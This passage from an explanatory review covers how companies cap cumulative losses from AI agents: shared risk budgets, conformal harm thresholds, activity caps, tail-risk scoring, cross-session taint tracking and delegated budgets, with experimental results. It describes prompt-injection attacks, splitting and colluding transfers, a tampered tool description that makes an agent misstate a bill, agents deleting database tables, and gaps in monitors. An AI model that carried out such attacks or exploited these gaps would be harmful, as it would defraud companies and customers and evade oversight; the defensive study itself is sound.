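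The budget also limited a simulated attack in which agents split a $1.5 million transfer into payments below the $50,000 cap. Per-action limits let the whole sum through. The budget let through $459,000 however finely the attacker split the transfer, because splitting does not change the total charge. When each agent could use at most 5% of the budget, the attacker moved only $200,000. The budget does not detect theft, so stolen money also uses up budget that honest agents need.

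The circuit breaker from the earlier comparison did worse because it trips only after losses are reported, and the agents keep buying in the meantime. During the surge they propose about 2.5 orders per step, so a ten-step reporting delay allows about 25 more orders. The budget avoids this delay because it counts each order's possible loss before the order goes out.

### Refused work and replenishment

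Routine orders alone use about 85% of the simulated budget, so only 14% of the surge orders went through. Some of the refused orders may have been good, since each agent had a sensible reason to buy before prices rose further. The study counts these refusals but does not estimate what they would cost the company.

A person can approve more orders after the budget runs out. The approved charges go into a separate account, so the company can see how much extra risk it chose to accept. With up to 50 such approvals in a period, 93% of the orders proposed after the surge went through, and exposure rose by $75,000. This only works if someone has time to approve the orders.

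Separate workflow budgets help when one workflow goes wrong. In another test, a runaway workflow used so much of a shared budget that only 48% of a neighbouring workflow's orders went through. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the company's budget raised the figure to 89%.

Oversight can also tighten as the budget runs low. The software can require a higher confidence level, drop low-value actions or send a batch of requests to a person. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compare this to a computer that slows programs down as its memory fills up. For the simulated purchases, moving from 95% to 99% confidence would raise the charge for a $50,000 order from $26,000 to about $32,000, so the same order would use more of the budget late in the day than in the morning.

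The budget has to refill, or the agents would eventually stop working. But refilling it at the start of each period gives a patient attacker a fresh allowance. In a simulated attack spread over three periods, 72% of the attacker's transfers went through. The researchers added a second budget, of 1.5 times the tolerance, that covered all three periods. Depending on the circumstances, it either stopped ordinary work or made no difference. They don't offer a refill schedule that keeps the agents working and also stops a patient attacker.

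### What happens when the charges are wrong

The ledgers guarantee only that the total of the charges stays within the budget. Real losses can still exceed it if the charges are too low. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this in several ways:

| Problem in the simulation | Share of runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Charges half as high as they should be | 32% |
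| Colluding agents' final transfers charged as refundable | 77% |
| A surge that cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same surge, with charges corrected after five steps | 39% |

Halving the charge lowers it from 52% of an order's value to 26%, barely more than the average loss of 25%. This leaves so little margin that a slightly bad day is enough to exceed the tolerance, yet nothing looks wrong in the ledgers. When the charge was four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed business went through. A company would notice that quickly and could correct it, which is a reason to start with high charges.

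The 77% figure shows how much depends on the registry, which is supposed to stop agents from mislabelling transfers. If the registry fails, the attackers in the simulation can move $1 million.

Correlated losses are harder to deal with because the charge may have been correct when it was made. If a supplier fails and can no longer refund anyone, every order placed with it loses more than usual. In the simulated surge, the average loss rose from 25% to 75% of an order's value. If this applied to all $481,000 of orders in a full budget, the company would lose about $361,000 on average.

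The 59% figure arises because the losses move together and because each loss becomes larger than the amount charged for it. If the losses had moved together but not grown, with every order having the same recovery rate on a given day and that rate varying as it did before the surge, a full budget would exceed the tolerance on only 5% of days. Most of the failures therefore come from charges that were out of date.

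Raising the charges during the surge works only if the software detects the change almost at once. With a five-step delay, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs. A ten-step delay was no better than never correcting the charges. The surge brings about 25 orders in ten steps. On a normal day, that many orders would use roughly 85% of the budget, so little of it is left to protect by then.

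### Why values-at-risk may not add up

Adding up values-at-risk can give a total that is far too low, even when each estimate is correct. Suppose 3% of the retailer's $90 refunds go to false claims. Each refund has a 97% chance of losing nothing, so its value-at-risk at 95% confidence is zero. The software would charge nothing for each refund, so 400 refunds would use none of the budget, even though they would lose $1,080 on average.

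With a second refund, the chance that at least one of the two independent claims is false rises to 5.9%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is $90, even though the two separate charges add up to zero.

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a good measure of risk should have. One is subadditivity, which means that the risk of a whole is never greater than the sum of the risks of its parts. Value-at-risk lacks this property. Heath points out in a talk abstract of the same title that a firm using value-at-risk therefore cannot properly divide a risk limit among its activities, which is what budgets for agents and workflows are meant to do.

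Expected shortfall, a common alternative, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases rather than the smallest loss among them. For one refund, the worst 5% of cases include the 3% in which the claim is false, so the expected shortfall is three-fifths of $90, or $54. For 400 refunds, the charges add up to $21,600. This total is high enough even if one fraudster is behind every claim on a bad day. If the claims are unrelated, it is far too high, because the average loss on the worst 5% of days is then less than $1,800.

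The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall in its market risk rules.

But in *Subadditivity Re–Examined* (2005), Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues argue that the problem is rare for most financial assets. Their main exceptions are assets whose prices hardly move for long periods and then jump, such as a currency with a fixed exchange rate that a government may suddenly devalue. In one of their examples, an asset has a 0.9% chance of a sudden loss of 10. Its value-at-risk at 99% confidence is 3.1, because the jump is slightly too rare to count. Spreading the same money over two such assets should make the investor safer, but it raises the figure to 4.9.

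Many agent actions resemble the exceptions, because most refunds, emails and file deletions do no harm but a few do a lot. The simulated purchases are different. The company loses something on nearly every order, so every order carries a charge. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recognise that value-at-risk is not subadditive. They use it because operators know it and it takes little computation to simulate, but they note that their budget could use another measure.

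### Do agents really act together?

In the simulated surge, many agents respond to the same event in the same way. To see whether this is realistic, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public tests, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They found that 22% of all tool calls were actions that change something outside the agent, such as paying, deleting or sending. Most runs contained only a few such actions, usually near the end, so a single agent rarely produced a surge.

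For τ-bench, they took 165 tasks that agents had attempted at least three times and treated the attempts at each task as a group of agents in the same situation. They then shuffled the actions among the tasks to measure how much agreement would occur by chance. The real agreement was far greater, by up to 198 standard deviations, so the agents' actions depended mainly on the task.

The 84% average for agents that met the same planted instruction comes from the AgentDojo runs. The average covers 35 instructions, and the lowest figure was 48%.

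These runs support the assumption that agents in the same situation often act alike, but they are weaker evidence about losses. Most τ-bench tasks have a correct solution, so competent agents ought to agree, and agreeing on a correct solution does no harm. The agents also did not act at the same time or draw on the same budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that shared triggers are "the common case", but test runs cannot show how often companies' agents encounter a shared trigger or how much money is at stake when they do.

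### Chen's insurance-style charges

The system in Chen's *Insuring Every Action* also sets money aside before an agent acts. It differs mainly in how it calculates the charge and what it has been applied to. The software first compares the proposed action with a fixed, safer alternative, such as drafting a payment for approval instead of sending it. It then quotes a charge, which is a cautious estimate of the extra loss from the proposed action. If the reserve can cover the charge, the software deducts it and issues a digital token for that action alone. The token stops working if the relevant data changes before the agent uses it, so if an employee refunds an order first, the agent cannot use the token to refund it again. If the reserve cannot cover the charge, the software carries out the safer alternative or refers the decision to a person.

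Chen's method does not return the unused part of a charge to the reserve after a harmless action. Insurers similarly hold money for claims that may never come.

The two systems also handle uncertainty differently. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set each action's charge at 95% confidence, while Chen starts with a chance of error for the whole run, such as 5%, and divides it among the actions. If 5% is divided equally among 400 actions, each charge must have a 99.9875% chance of being high enough. As with the risk budgets for small chances of failure, the chance that at least one charge is too low is then at most 5%, provided each estimate is as reliable as stated.

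Applied to the 400 refunds with 3% false claims, the three methods give very different totals:

| Method | Charge for one refund | Charge for 400 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk at 95% | $0 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall in the worst 5% of cases | $54 | $21,600 |
| Value-at-risk with a 5% chance of error divided among 400 refunds | $90 | $36,000 |

The last method charges the full face value, so for refunds like these it is no better than a simple cap on the amount paid.

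Chen's basic system avoids such charges by letting payments below a cap through for free. This creates a gap. One $500 refund requires a reserve of 675, so a budget of 500 stops it, but ten $50 coupons require no reserve at all. Chen closes the gap by charging for the running total. If E is the total paid to one customer within a rolling period, the reserve for everything above $50 is:

1.5 × (E − 50)

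The first $50 coupon adds no charge, and each of the next nine adds 75, for a total of 675 again. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* uses this kind of rule to prove that splitting an action into smaller ones does not reduce the total charge. Each charge is the increase in a function of the running total, so the sum of the charges depends only on where the running total starts and ends.

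This still lets some of the money out. With a budget of 500, the software would pay seven coupons, worth $350, before refusing the eighth. Chen therefore calculates the charge for all ten before paying any of them, which works only if the software can identify the ten as belonging together. Like any total for one customer, this approach also misses a fraudster who uses 400 names.

#### Chen's experiments

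Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe Chen's system as one that controls a single run. The system's design lets agents share a reserve, but in the database experiment, the largest, each run had its own. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the system would contain 50 agents responding to the same alert.

It does show a weakness that any budget can have. Chen recorded 360 runs in which three models proposed changes to a database, then replayed them with different budgets. With a budget of 6,250, no run deleted a whole table, and the average loss was $227. With 6,500, which was enough to cover a deletion, 53% of runs deleted a whole table, and the average loss rose to $947, compared with about $1,075 with no budget. A budget large enough for a long day of ordinary work may also be large enough for one disastrous action, which is another reason to limit the most dangerous actions separately.

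The right size for the reserve also varies greatly between kinds of work. By Chen's measure, letting agents use half of their authority required a reserve of 289 in simulated customer refunds and 6,457 in the database runs. The second figure is uncertain because another passage of the paper puts it above 8,000. As in the purchasing simulation, these amounts depend on losses that Chen chose.

In a smaller experiment, three models worked on a real database program, attempting each of two tasks five times. A budget of 500 prevented all losses in all 30 runs, but it was too small to cover any harmful action, so banning those actions would have had the same effect. The models often tried again after a refusal, making between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals on average, depending on the model and task. With a budget of 6,500, two models deleted a table in all five attempts at one task, and the third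 did so in two. The same budget can therefore allow different losses if the company changes its model.

#### Passing some of the loss to an insurer

A company can also pay an insurer to take on part of the loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes contracts that cover one monitored run of an agent rather than a whole product. The insurer sets the premium, deductible and payout limit. It can also require a review, confine the agent to a test environment or stop it before a loss occurs. A record of the agent's actions serves as evidence for a claim.

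Suppose the deductible is $1,000 and the insurer pays at most $5,000. If a run loses $4,000, the insurer pays $3,000. If it loses $20,000, the insurer pays $5,000 and the company bears the other $15,000. Such insurance makes moderate losses easier to plan for, but the company still needs its own budget to keep a run from losing $20,000.

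## Choosing the limit

Before a company can enforce a budget, someone has to decide how large it should be. The limit can come from past runs, from a tolerated rate of harm or from the worst losses the company could bear. These methods can give quite different answers. Suppose the retailer has records of 99 days on which its agent paid refunds of $90:

| Basis for the limit | Calculation | Refunds allowed per day |
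|---|---|---|
| Past runs | On 95 of the 99 days, the agent made 180 refunds or fewer | 180 |
| Tolerated rate of harm | With a limit of 150, serious fraud would have got through on four days, which just meets a target of 5% | 150 |
| Worst cases | On the worst days half the claims are false, so a refund loses $45 on average, and the retailer can afford to lose $5,000 | 111 |

### Limits from past runs

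*RATION*, which researchers at Purdue University and the AI company Perplexity published in October 2026, uses past runs to protect agents from planted instructions. A language model sorts past requests into types of task, such as booking trips or reviewing accounts. For each type, the system lists the tools agents used and records three quantities per run: tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). The cap on each quantity is the 95th percentile, so about 95% of past runs stayed at or below it. If there are fewer than 20 past runs, the cap is the highest value among them.

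The system also takes limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum of three emails. It blocks any call that breaks one of these limits or uses a tool not on the list. If a call exceeds one of the three caps, the system instead holds it once, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises that cap by half.

The researchers tested the system on four sets of tasks with planted instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted. Each cell gives the result without a defence and then with the system:

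| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

DTap is the best guide to current agents because it used GPT-5.4, while the other three tests used the older GPT-4.1. Without any defence, none of the AgentDyn attacks and 0.2% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, so a defence had almost nothing to prevent. The benefit of the defence varied widely across DTap's 14 kinds of work. The attack success rate fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service, but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medical work.

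Most of the improvement did not come from the caps. The researchers switched on the controls one after another and measured the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Controls in use | DTap (telecoms tasks) | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| The user's limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also the list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
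| Also the caps from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The caps made no difference to attacks on the telecoms tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped most of the attacks that remained, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. Totals stated by the user, such as "at most three emails", prevented more attacks there than the caps did. This comparison may understate the caps' effect, because they were applied last and could only stop attacks that had got past everything else.

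The system also helped when there was no attacker. In 12 runs, the agent needed a web page that was missing. It acted unsafely in ten of them without a defence and in none with the system. The unsafe behaviour was mostly probing other pages that the user had not mentioned. The paper attributes the improvement to the caps, but it reports this result only for all the controls together.

#### How strict the caps are

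A cap set at the 95th percentile of normal runs stops about 5% of them. With three such caps, between 5% and 15% of normal runs will exceed at least one, depending on how often the same run exceeds several. A company with 1,000 normal runs a day should therefore expect 50 to 150 of them to be interrupted.

In the tests, the choice of percentile hardly mattered. On AgentDyn, 1.1% of attacks succeeded with caps at the 80th percentile, 1.4% at the 95th and 1.0% at the highest value observed. Useful work barely changed either, even though caps at the 80th percentile interrupt far more normal runs, probably because the agent only has to make one more attempt after each interruption. If an employee had to deal with each interruption, caps at the 80th percentile would create about four times as much work as caps at the 95th.

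The caps do not limit the total, because each interruption raises the cap. If the cap is 20 tool calls, the system holds the 21st call and raises the cap to 30. If the agent keeps going, the system holds the 31st, 46th, 68th, 102nd, 152nd, 228th and 342nd calls. An agent could make 400 calls with only eight interruptions, and it could answer each one by proposing the same action again. The researchers chose this response for tests that ran without people, and suggest that a product could ask the user instead.

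The counts also reset with each task. If every refund request is a separate task, 400 refunds are 400 short runs, and none comes near its cap.

Even a strict cap would only detect unusual amounts of activity. In one attack, the attacker changed a billing tool's description to include a false rule about rounding up. When the user asked how much they owed on an internet bill, the agent looked it up once, received the correct figure of $75.89 and told the user $80.00. The number of calls was normal. Checking that nobody had altered the tool descriptions stopped nearly all attacks of this kind.

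A company that has no past runs can generate artificial requests and record how the agent handles them. In the tests, limits set this way protected agents about as well as limits set from past runs, but they can be too tight for real work. On ASB, the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%.

### Limits from a tolerated rate of harm

Yu and colleagues start from how much harm a company would accept, which a percentile of past runs doesn't take into account. In their method, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), a program gives each proposed action a danger score from 0 to 1. A gate stops the run before the first action that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets the agent do more work but also more harm.

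To choose the threshold, the company takes n recorded runs in which nothing stopped the agent. For each possible threshold, it works out how many of those runs would have done harm before the gate stopped them. It then picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

(1 + number of runs with harm) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the risk budget, the share of runs in which the company will tolerate harm. With 99 runs and a budget of 5%, the left side is the number of harmful runs plus one, divided by 100, so at most four runs may contain harm. If four runs contain harm at a threshold of 0.6 and five do at 0.7, the company chooses 0.6. Adding 1 counts the next run as harmful, which makes the choice slightly cautious.

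The formula also determines how many recorded runs a company needs. Even if none of them contains harm, the left side is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so 99 runs cannot support a budget below 1%. A budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 runs. Since the agent must not be stopped during these runs, a company would want to record dangerous work in a test environment.

If future runs resemble the recorded ones, the average share of runs with harm will be no higher than α, even if the danger scores are poor. Poor scores make the gate stop more harmless runs.

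#### Why the formula counts runs

A limit on the share of harmful steps would permit much more harm than the same limit on the share of harmful runs. Suppose every run has 20 steps and 40% of runs end with a leak, which is a single harmful step. Only 2% of all steps are then harmful, so a safeguard that tolerates 5% could allow every step and stay within its limit. This helps explain why the step-based safeguard in the earlier AgentDojo test often let through as many harmful runs as no safeguard.

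An average can also hide which part of an action goes wrong. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and text of an email. About 12% of the fields in their data were targets, such as a recipient or a bank account. If a company accepts that attackers may alter 1% of all fields, attackers who alter only targets could change about 8% of them. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, attackers altered only 2.9% of fields, but these included every target they attacked.

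A separate budget for each kind of field solves this problem if there are enough examples. Fields that hold passwords or other credentials were so rare that no calibration set had more than 22 of them. With 22 examples, the lowest budget the formula allows is about 4.3%.

#### Results on AgentDojo

G-CARB is a version of CARB that limits which earlier records the scoring program can use. When an agent is about to send an email, for example, the program considers only records connected to that email, such as a file whose contents appear in the text. Without this limit, unrelated records can raise the score. The program adds 0.26 to the score of an outgoing action if the agent read an unrelated private file earlier.

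Yu and colleagues used 984 AgentDojo runs from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. They randomly split the runs in half 200 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. Average harm stayed within the budget. Qwen2.5's task completion rate was 10.2 percentage points higher with G-CARB than with a gate that used the whole history at a 5% budget, and Qwen3's was 8.1 points higher at a 10% budget.

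But randomly selecting the same number of earlier records worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from using fewer records, not from choosing connected ones. The choice of records did matter in an artificial test that included harmless runs designed to resemble leaks. Both methods stopped every leak, but random selection also stopped two-thirds of the harmless runs, while G-CARB stopped none of them.

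These are the AgentDojo results with random selection, which are close to G-CARB's:

| Model and budget | Runs with harm | Runs stopped | Tasks completed before any stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no gate | 13.3% | 0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 2.5% | 2.2% | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

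Without a gate, 22.5% of Qwen3's runs did harm. A 5% budget reduced this to 4.1%, but only by stopping almost every run, including nearly all the harmless ones.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of recorded runs, but a company has only one set. With 99 runs, a 5% budget and finely graded scores, the true rate of harm at the chosen threshold has about a 44% chance of being above 5% and about a 9% chance of being above 8%. A company that needs more certainty has to record more runs or choose a lower budget.

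A limit on the rate of harmful runs also does not limit their total number. With a 5% budget, 1,000 runs a day could mean 50 harmful runs a day, and 10,000 runs could mean 500. To hold the number at ten a day, the company would have to lower the budget to 1% for 1,000 runs and 0.1% for 10,000.

Only what the company has defined in advance counts as harm. In the AgentDojo test, a run counts as harmful whether it causes one harmful event or several, and however serious they are. The program recognises some leaks by looking for an exact marker in the outgoing text, so it could miss a leak the agent paraphrased. Nobody has independently checked its labels.

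### Limits from the worst cases

A third approach sets the limit by the worst outcomes, because neither a percentile of activity nor a rate of harmful runs reflects how bad the harm could be. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) give each run a budget of 20 points, which all its steps share. The "tail" in the title refers to rare but very harmful outcomes.

Fixed rules assign each step a score in points, and a language model then adjusts it. Under the rules alone, reading a file that contains no personal data uses 0.4 points, so an agent could read 50 such files before using up its budget. Sending one email outside the company uses at least 38.9 points, nearly twice the budget. The agent can send such an email only if the model lowers the score enough, so the budget may sometimes block a single action rather than limit how many the agent takes.

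The same action can have different results, because the model may write a harmless email on one attempt and include a password on another. The system therefore generates 200 possible outputs for each proposed action, estimates the loss from each, and takes a weighted average of the 11 largest losses. The result is close to the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

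Suppose 190 of the outputs would use 1 point each and the other ten would use 15 points each. The overall average is 1.7 points, but the average of the 11 highest is about 13.7. If the run has 12 points left, the system rejects the action, even though the overall average would fit. The agent can then propose an alternative. After repeated rejections, for example three, the run ends with a standard safe reply.

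#### Results and what they support

Pan and colleagues tested the system on ASB with four large models. It reduced the average success rate of attacks in the user's own prompt from 76.9% to 45.2%, and of attacks planted in material that the agent read from 48.6% to 29.7%. When there was no attack, the agents completed slightly more tasks with the defence (63.6%) than without it (61.8%).

On AgentDojo, the budget cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%. For GPT-5.2 the rate fell only from 6.8% to 1.4%, because the newer model resisted most attacks without the budget. Llama 3, Qwen2 and GPT-4o all date from 2024, and GPT-5.2 was about a year old when the paper came out in November 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how much protection the budget would add to current models.

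The researchers also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. When they used the average cost of all the outputs instead of the worst ones, the success rate of attacks in the user's prompt rose from 45.2% to 78.9%. Some of this rise may be because average costs are lower than worst-case costs, which makes a budget of 20 points a much looser limit. A fairer test would have lowered the budget as well.

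Without any budget, 85.5% of these attacks succeeded. This confirms that the system must be able to reject actions, but it does not show that a shared budget works better than a separate limit on each step.

The system gives the most costly outputs extra weight, but with the published settings the largest of the 11 weights is only about 5% higher than the smallest. Removing the weights should therefore change very little, so it is hard to explain why the attack success rate rose to 62.5%. The other comparisons may also reflect something besides the part the researchers removed.

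Pan and colleagues tried seven budgets between 5 and 10,000 points and chose 20, which balanced safety with useful work in their tests. They did not base it on a loss that anyone had said they could bear. A company could instead set its budget in dollars, starting from the loss it can afford, but it would then depend on accurate prices for each action. Generating the extra outputs also takes time, and the whole system needed 2.34 times as much computation as an agent with no defence.

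As with the other two methods, each run starts with a new budget. An organisation that wants to limit its losses over 400 runs also needs a budget that those runs share.

### False alarms and missed harm

Any limit will stop some harmless runs (false alarms) and let some harmful ones through. A stricter limit reduces missed harm but causes more false alarms. Which of the two the company controls depends on the method. A cap set at the 95th percentile will interrupt about 5% of normal runs, but the company won't know how much harm will get through. If it instead sets a 5% budget for harmful runs, it knows roughly how much harm to expect, but not how many harmless runs the gate will stop.

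How many harmless runs the gate stops depends on whether the danger scores separate them from harmful ones. Yu and colleagues prove that if a share p of runs would do harm and the harmless runs have the same scores, a gate with a budget of α must prevent at least 1 − α/p of the harmless runs from finishing. If 20% of runs are harmful and the budget is 5%, the gate must stop at least 75% of the harmless runs.

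Published false alarm rates can include failures that were not false alarms. For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Pan and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 36.68% for their system, which missed 3.93% of the harm. But that false alarm rate equals the share of tasks that the agent did not complete, whatever the reason. By this measure, an agent with no defence has a false alarm rate of 43.26%, although it has nothing that could raise an alarm. The system's true false alarm rate is therefore unknown and could be much lower than 36.68%.

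#### What each mistake costs

The best balance depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose an employee spends $5 of working time on each run that the gate stops and always prevents any further harm. For 1,000 runs, the Qwen2.5 results above would give these total costs:

| Budget | Runs stopped | Runs with harm | Total cost if harm costs $20 | If harm costs $50 | If harm costs $90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
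| No gate | 0 | 133 | **$2,660** | $6,650 | $11,970 |
| 10% | 332 | 77 | $3,200 | $5,510 | $8,590 |
| 5% | 515 | 35 | $3,275 | **$4,325** | $5,725 |
| 2.5% | 977 | 22 | $5,325 | $5,985 | $6,865 |
| Employee handles every run | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | **$5,000** |

If a harmful run costs less than about $26, the company should not use the gate. If it costs more than about $69, an employee should handle every run. The 5% budget is cheapest between these two figures, and the 10% and 2.5% budgets are never the cheapest. A better scoring program would widen the range in which a gate is worth using.

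The calculation assumes that the employee never gets tired or overlooks anything. It also uses an average cost, so it doesn't apply if one harmful run could bankrupt the company. In that case, the company needs a limit based on the worst cases even if it costs more on an average day.

### Who decides the tolerable total

None of these methods can determine how much harm is acceptable, so someone has to choose the limit, such as the 5% or the $5,000. Reid and colleagues leave this decision to the organisation that deploys the agent. They note that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the potential harm is minor, and that high-stakes uses need stronger controls.

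That organisation knows its own finances, but it does not always bear the loss. If an agent leaks customer files, the customers suffer much of the harm. They might not accept a 5% rate that makes financial sense for the organisation.

A manager who wants to launch an agent can also manipulate the choice by looking at the test results first and then picking a limit that the agent meets. *agent-risk* (2026), which describes a way to assess changes to agents, therefore recommends declaring the rule before anyone reads the results.

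Even AI developers often avoid putting a number on the risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 3% for defining its risk tolerance, because its safety framework referred only to "appropriate" or "acceptable" levels. The assessment recommends stating the maximum risk for each area as a probability and a severity, measured in terms such as economic damage or lives lost. A retailer could, for example, accept no more than a 1% chance per year of losing over $50,000 because of its agents.

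Setting a limit for each area does not determine how much risk is acceptable overall. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), methods for combining separate risks into one judgement remain underdeveloped for the most advanced AI systems. A company whose agents can lose money, leak files and delete records has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It may be within all three limits and still face more total risk than its directors would accept.

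The law only partly settles where to set the limit. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout a system's life, with regular review and updating. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the Act for placing much lighter duties on the organisations that deploy these systems, even though they choose an agent's tools and permissions.

### When tasks or models change

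A limit based on past behaviour can become wrong as soon as the behaviour changes. In the AgentDojo tests with a 5% budget, the median G-CARB threshold was 0.58 for Qwen2.5 and 0.25 for Qwen3, even though the models are from the same family. A company that switched from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and kept the old threshold would let through many actions that the new calibration would stop. If it switched from Qwen3 to Qwen2.5 and kept the old threshold, it would stop work unnecessarily.

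The statistical guarantees also do not carry over when the agent or its work changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an audit whose results stay valid however often someone checks them, but only for one unchanged agent on independently drawn tasks. Changes in the work can be harder to notice than a new model because nobody announces them. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) adds an alarm for such drift, which staff can check at any time without raising the chance of a false alarm above a set level.

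If a request fits none of the known task types, *RATION* allows every available tool and applies the highest cap from any other type. This avoids blocking legitimate work, but it gives the agent the most freedom on tasks the company knows little about. A company that is more worried about losses could start with the lowest caps instead.

Frequent recalibration can let the limit itself escalate in small steps. Suppose a company resets its cap every month to the 95th percentile of the previous month's runs, and the agent's activity grows by 10% a month. After a year the cap is more than three times as high, although no month looked unusual and nobody decided to accept more risk.

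One way to prevent this is to keep the cap on unusual activity separate from the limit on total losses. A new model or new work is a reason to recalculate the cap, but not to raise the loss limit.

The company also needs a plan for the period just after a change. Under CARB's formula, 19 runs with the new model can support a budget no lower than 5%, and 99 runs a budget no lower than 1%. Until the company has enough runs, it has to rely on something else, such as a test environment or an employee who approves each action.

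## Measuring cumulative impact across tools, sessions and agents

However the company chooses a limit, someone has to measure the total it applies to. Suppose the retailer lets its agents read the records of at most 100 customers a day. One day, the logs of the customer database, the billing system and the help desk each show that agents read the records of 40 customers. The total could be anywhere from 40 customers, if all three logs cover the same people, to 120, which would break the limit.

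### Sums and distinct counts

To find out, the software has to recognise the same person in all three systems. One system may list her under a customer number, another under an email address and the third under a phone number. If the software cannot match these records, it counts her three times.

The right count depends on the harm. To estimate how many people a leak could affect, the retailer needs to count distinct customers. But that count doesn't distinguish a customer whose name the agent read once from one whose address, card details and complaints it collected from three systems. It also leaves out repeat disclosures. If the agent sends the same 40 customers' records to three outsiders, the count is still 40, even though the agent has made 120 disclosures.

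Downtime can overlap too. Two agents that each take the website offline for 30 minutes cause an hour of downtime if the outages don't overlap, but only 30 minutes if they coincide. Payments are simpler, because two refunds of $90 always total $180.

### Totals that outlast a session

If an agent may spend $200 a day and the software enforces this by capping each session at $100, three sessions in a day can spend $300 without any exceeding its cap. The software therefore has to keep the daily total in a ledger outside the sessions, under an identifier that stays the same from one session to the next.

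Harmful combinations can also be split between sessions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that checks each action against earlier ones in the same session. In tests based on AgentDojo, 75% to 100% of attempted data leaks succeeded without the system, depending on the kind of work, and none succeeded with it. But when the agent read the data in one session and sent it in another, the system allowed both actions. Muruaga leaves tracking across sessions to future work.

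Within a session, the monitor in *NEXUS* (2026) keeps a list of the sensitive items an agent has read and flags any later attempt to send them outside. It also counts blocked attempts, so after three blocked deletions even an ordinary read needs confirmation.

A longer memory makes it hard to decide when a warning flag should expire. If an agent reads a confidential record on Monday and the flag never expires, the company will hold the agent's outside emails forever, but if the flag expires that night, the agent may still have a copy of the record in its notes. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast in a note on day 1. On day 4, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the note and includes the forecast in the report.

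The program NeuroTaint labels the saved note with its source and recovers the label when the agent retrieves the note. A company could similarly keep each of its warning flags for as long as the agent can retrieve a copy of the data.

NeuroTaint also compares meanings, so it can often detect a paraphrase. If no content from the source remains, it tests whether the agent would have taken the same action without that source. Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios, half of which had data or influence flowing from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these flows and raised 16 false alarms. An existing method that relies mainly on which tools the agent used missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved repeated paraphrasing or delayed retrieval, which a long-running agent is likely to produce. NeuroTaint works from logs after the event,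 so it can correct a record of exposure but cannot stop the action.

### Charging delegated work

An agent can hand part of a task to another agent, called a sub-agent. If an agent with a $500 budget starts two sub-agents and each gets its own $500, the three can together spend $1,500.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, avoids this by charging each payment to both the sub-agent and its parent, so the agents' combined spending stays within the top agent's limit. A $90 payment by a sub-agent then appears in two ledgers. The company has to read its total spending from the top ledger, because adding the two would count the payment twice and give $180.

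Muruaga's system starts each sub-agent's usage count at its parent's current total. If the parent has used 0.6 of a budget of 1, the sub-agent can use at most 0.4. The proof covers a single chain of delegation, so it does not rule out two sub-agents working in parallel and using 0.4 each. Preventing that also requires a shared ledger.

A shared budget can also be counted twice when separate branches of work merge. Suppose two sub-agents ask the same specialist agent for help, and each offers it the $100 left in their shared budget. The specialist appears to have $200. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) prevents this by giving every unit of budget one owner at a time and merging two budgets only if they have no units in common.

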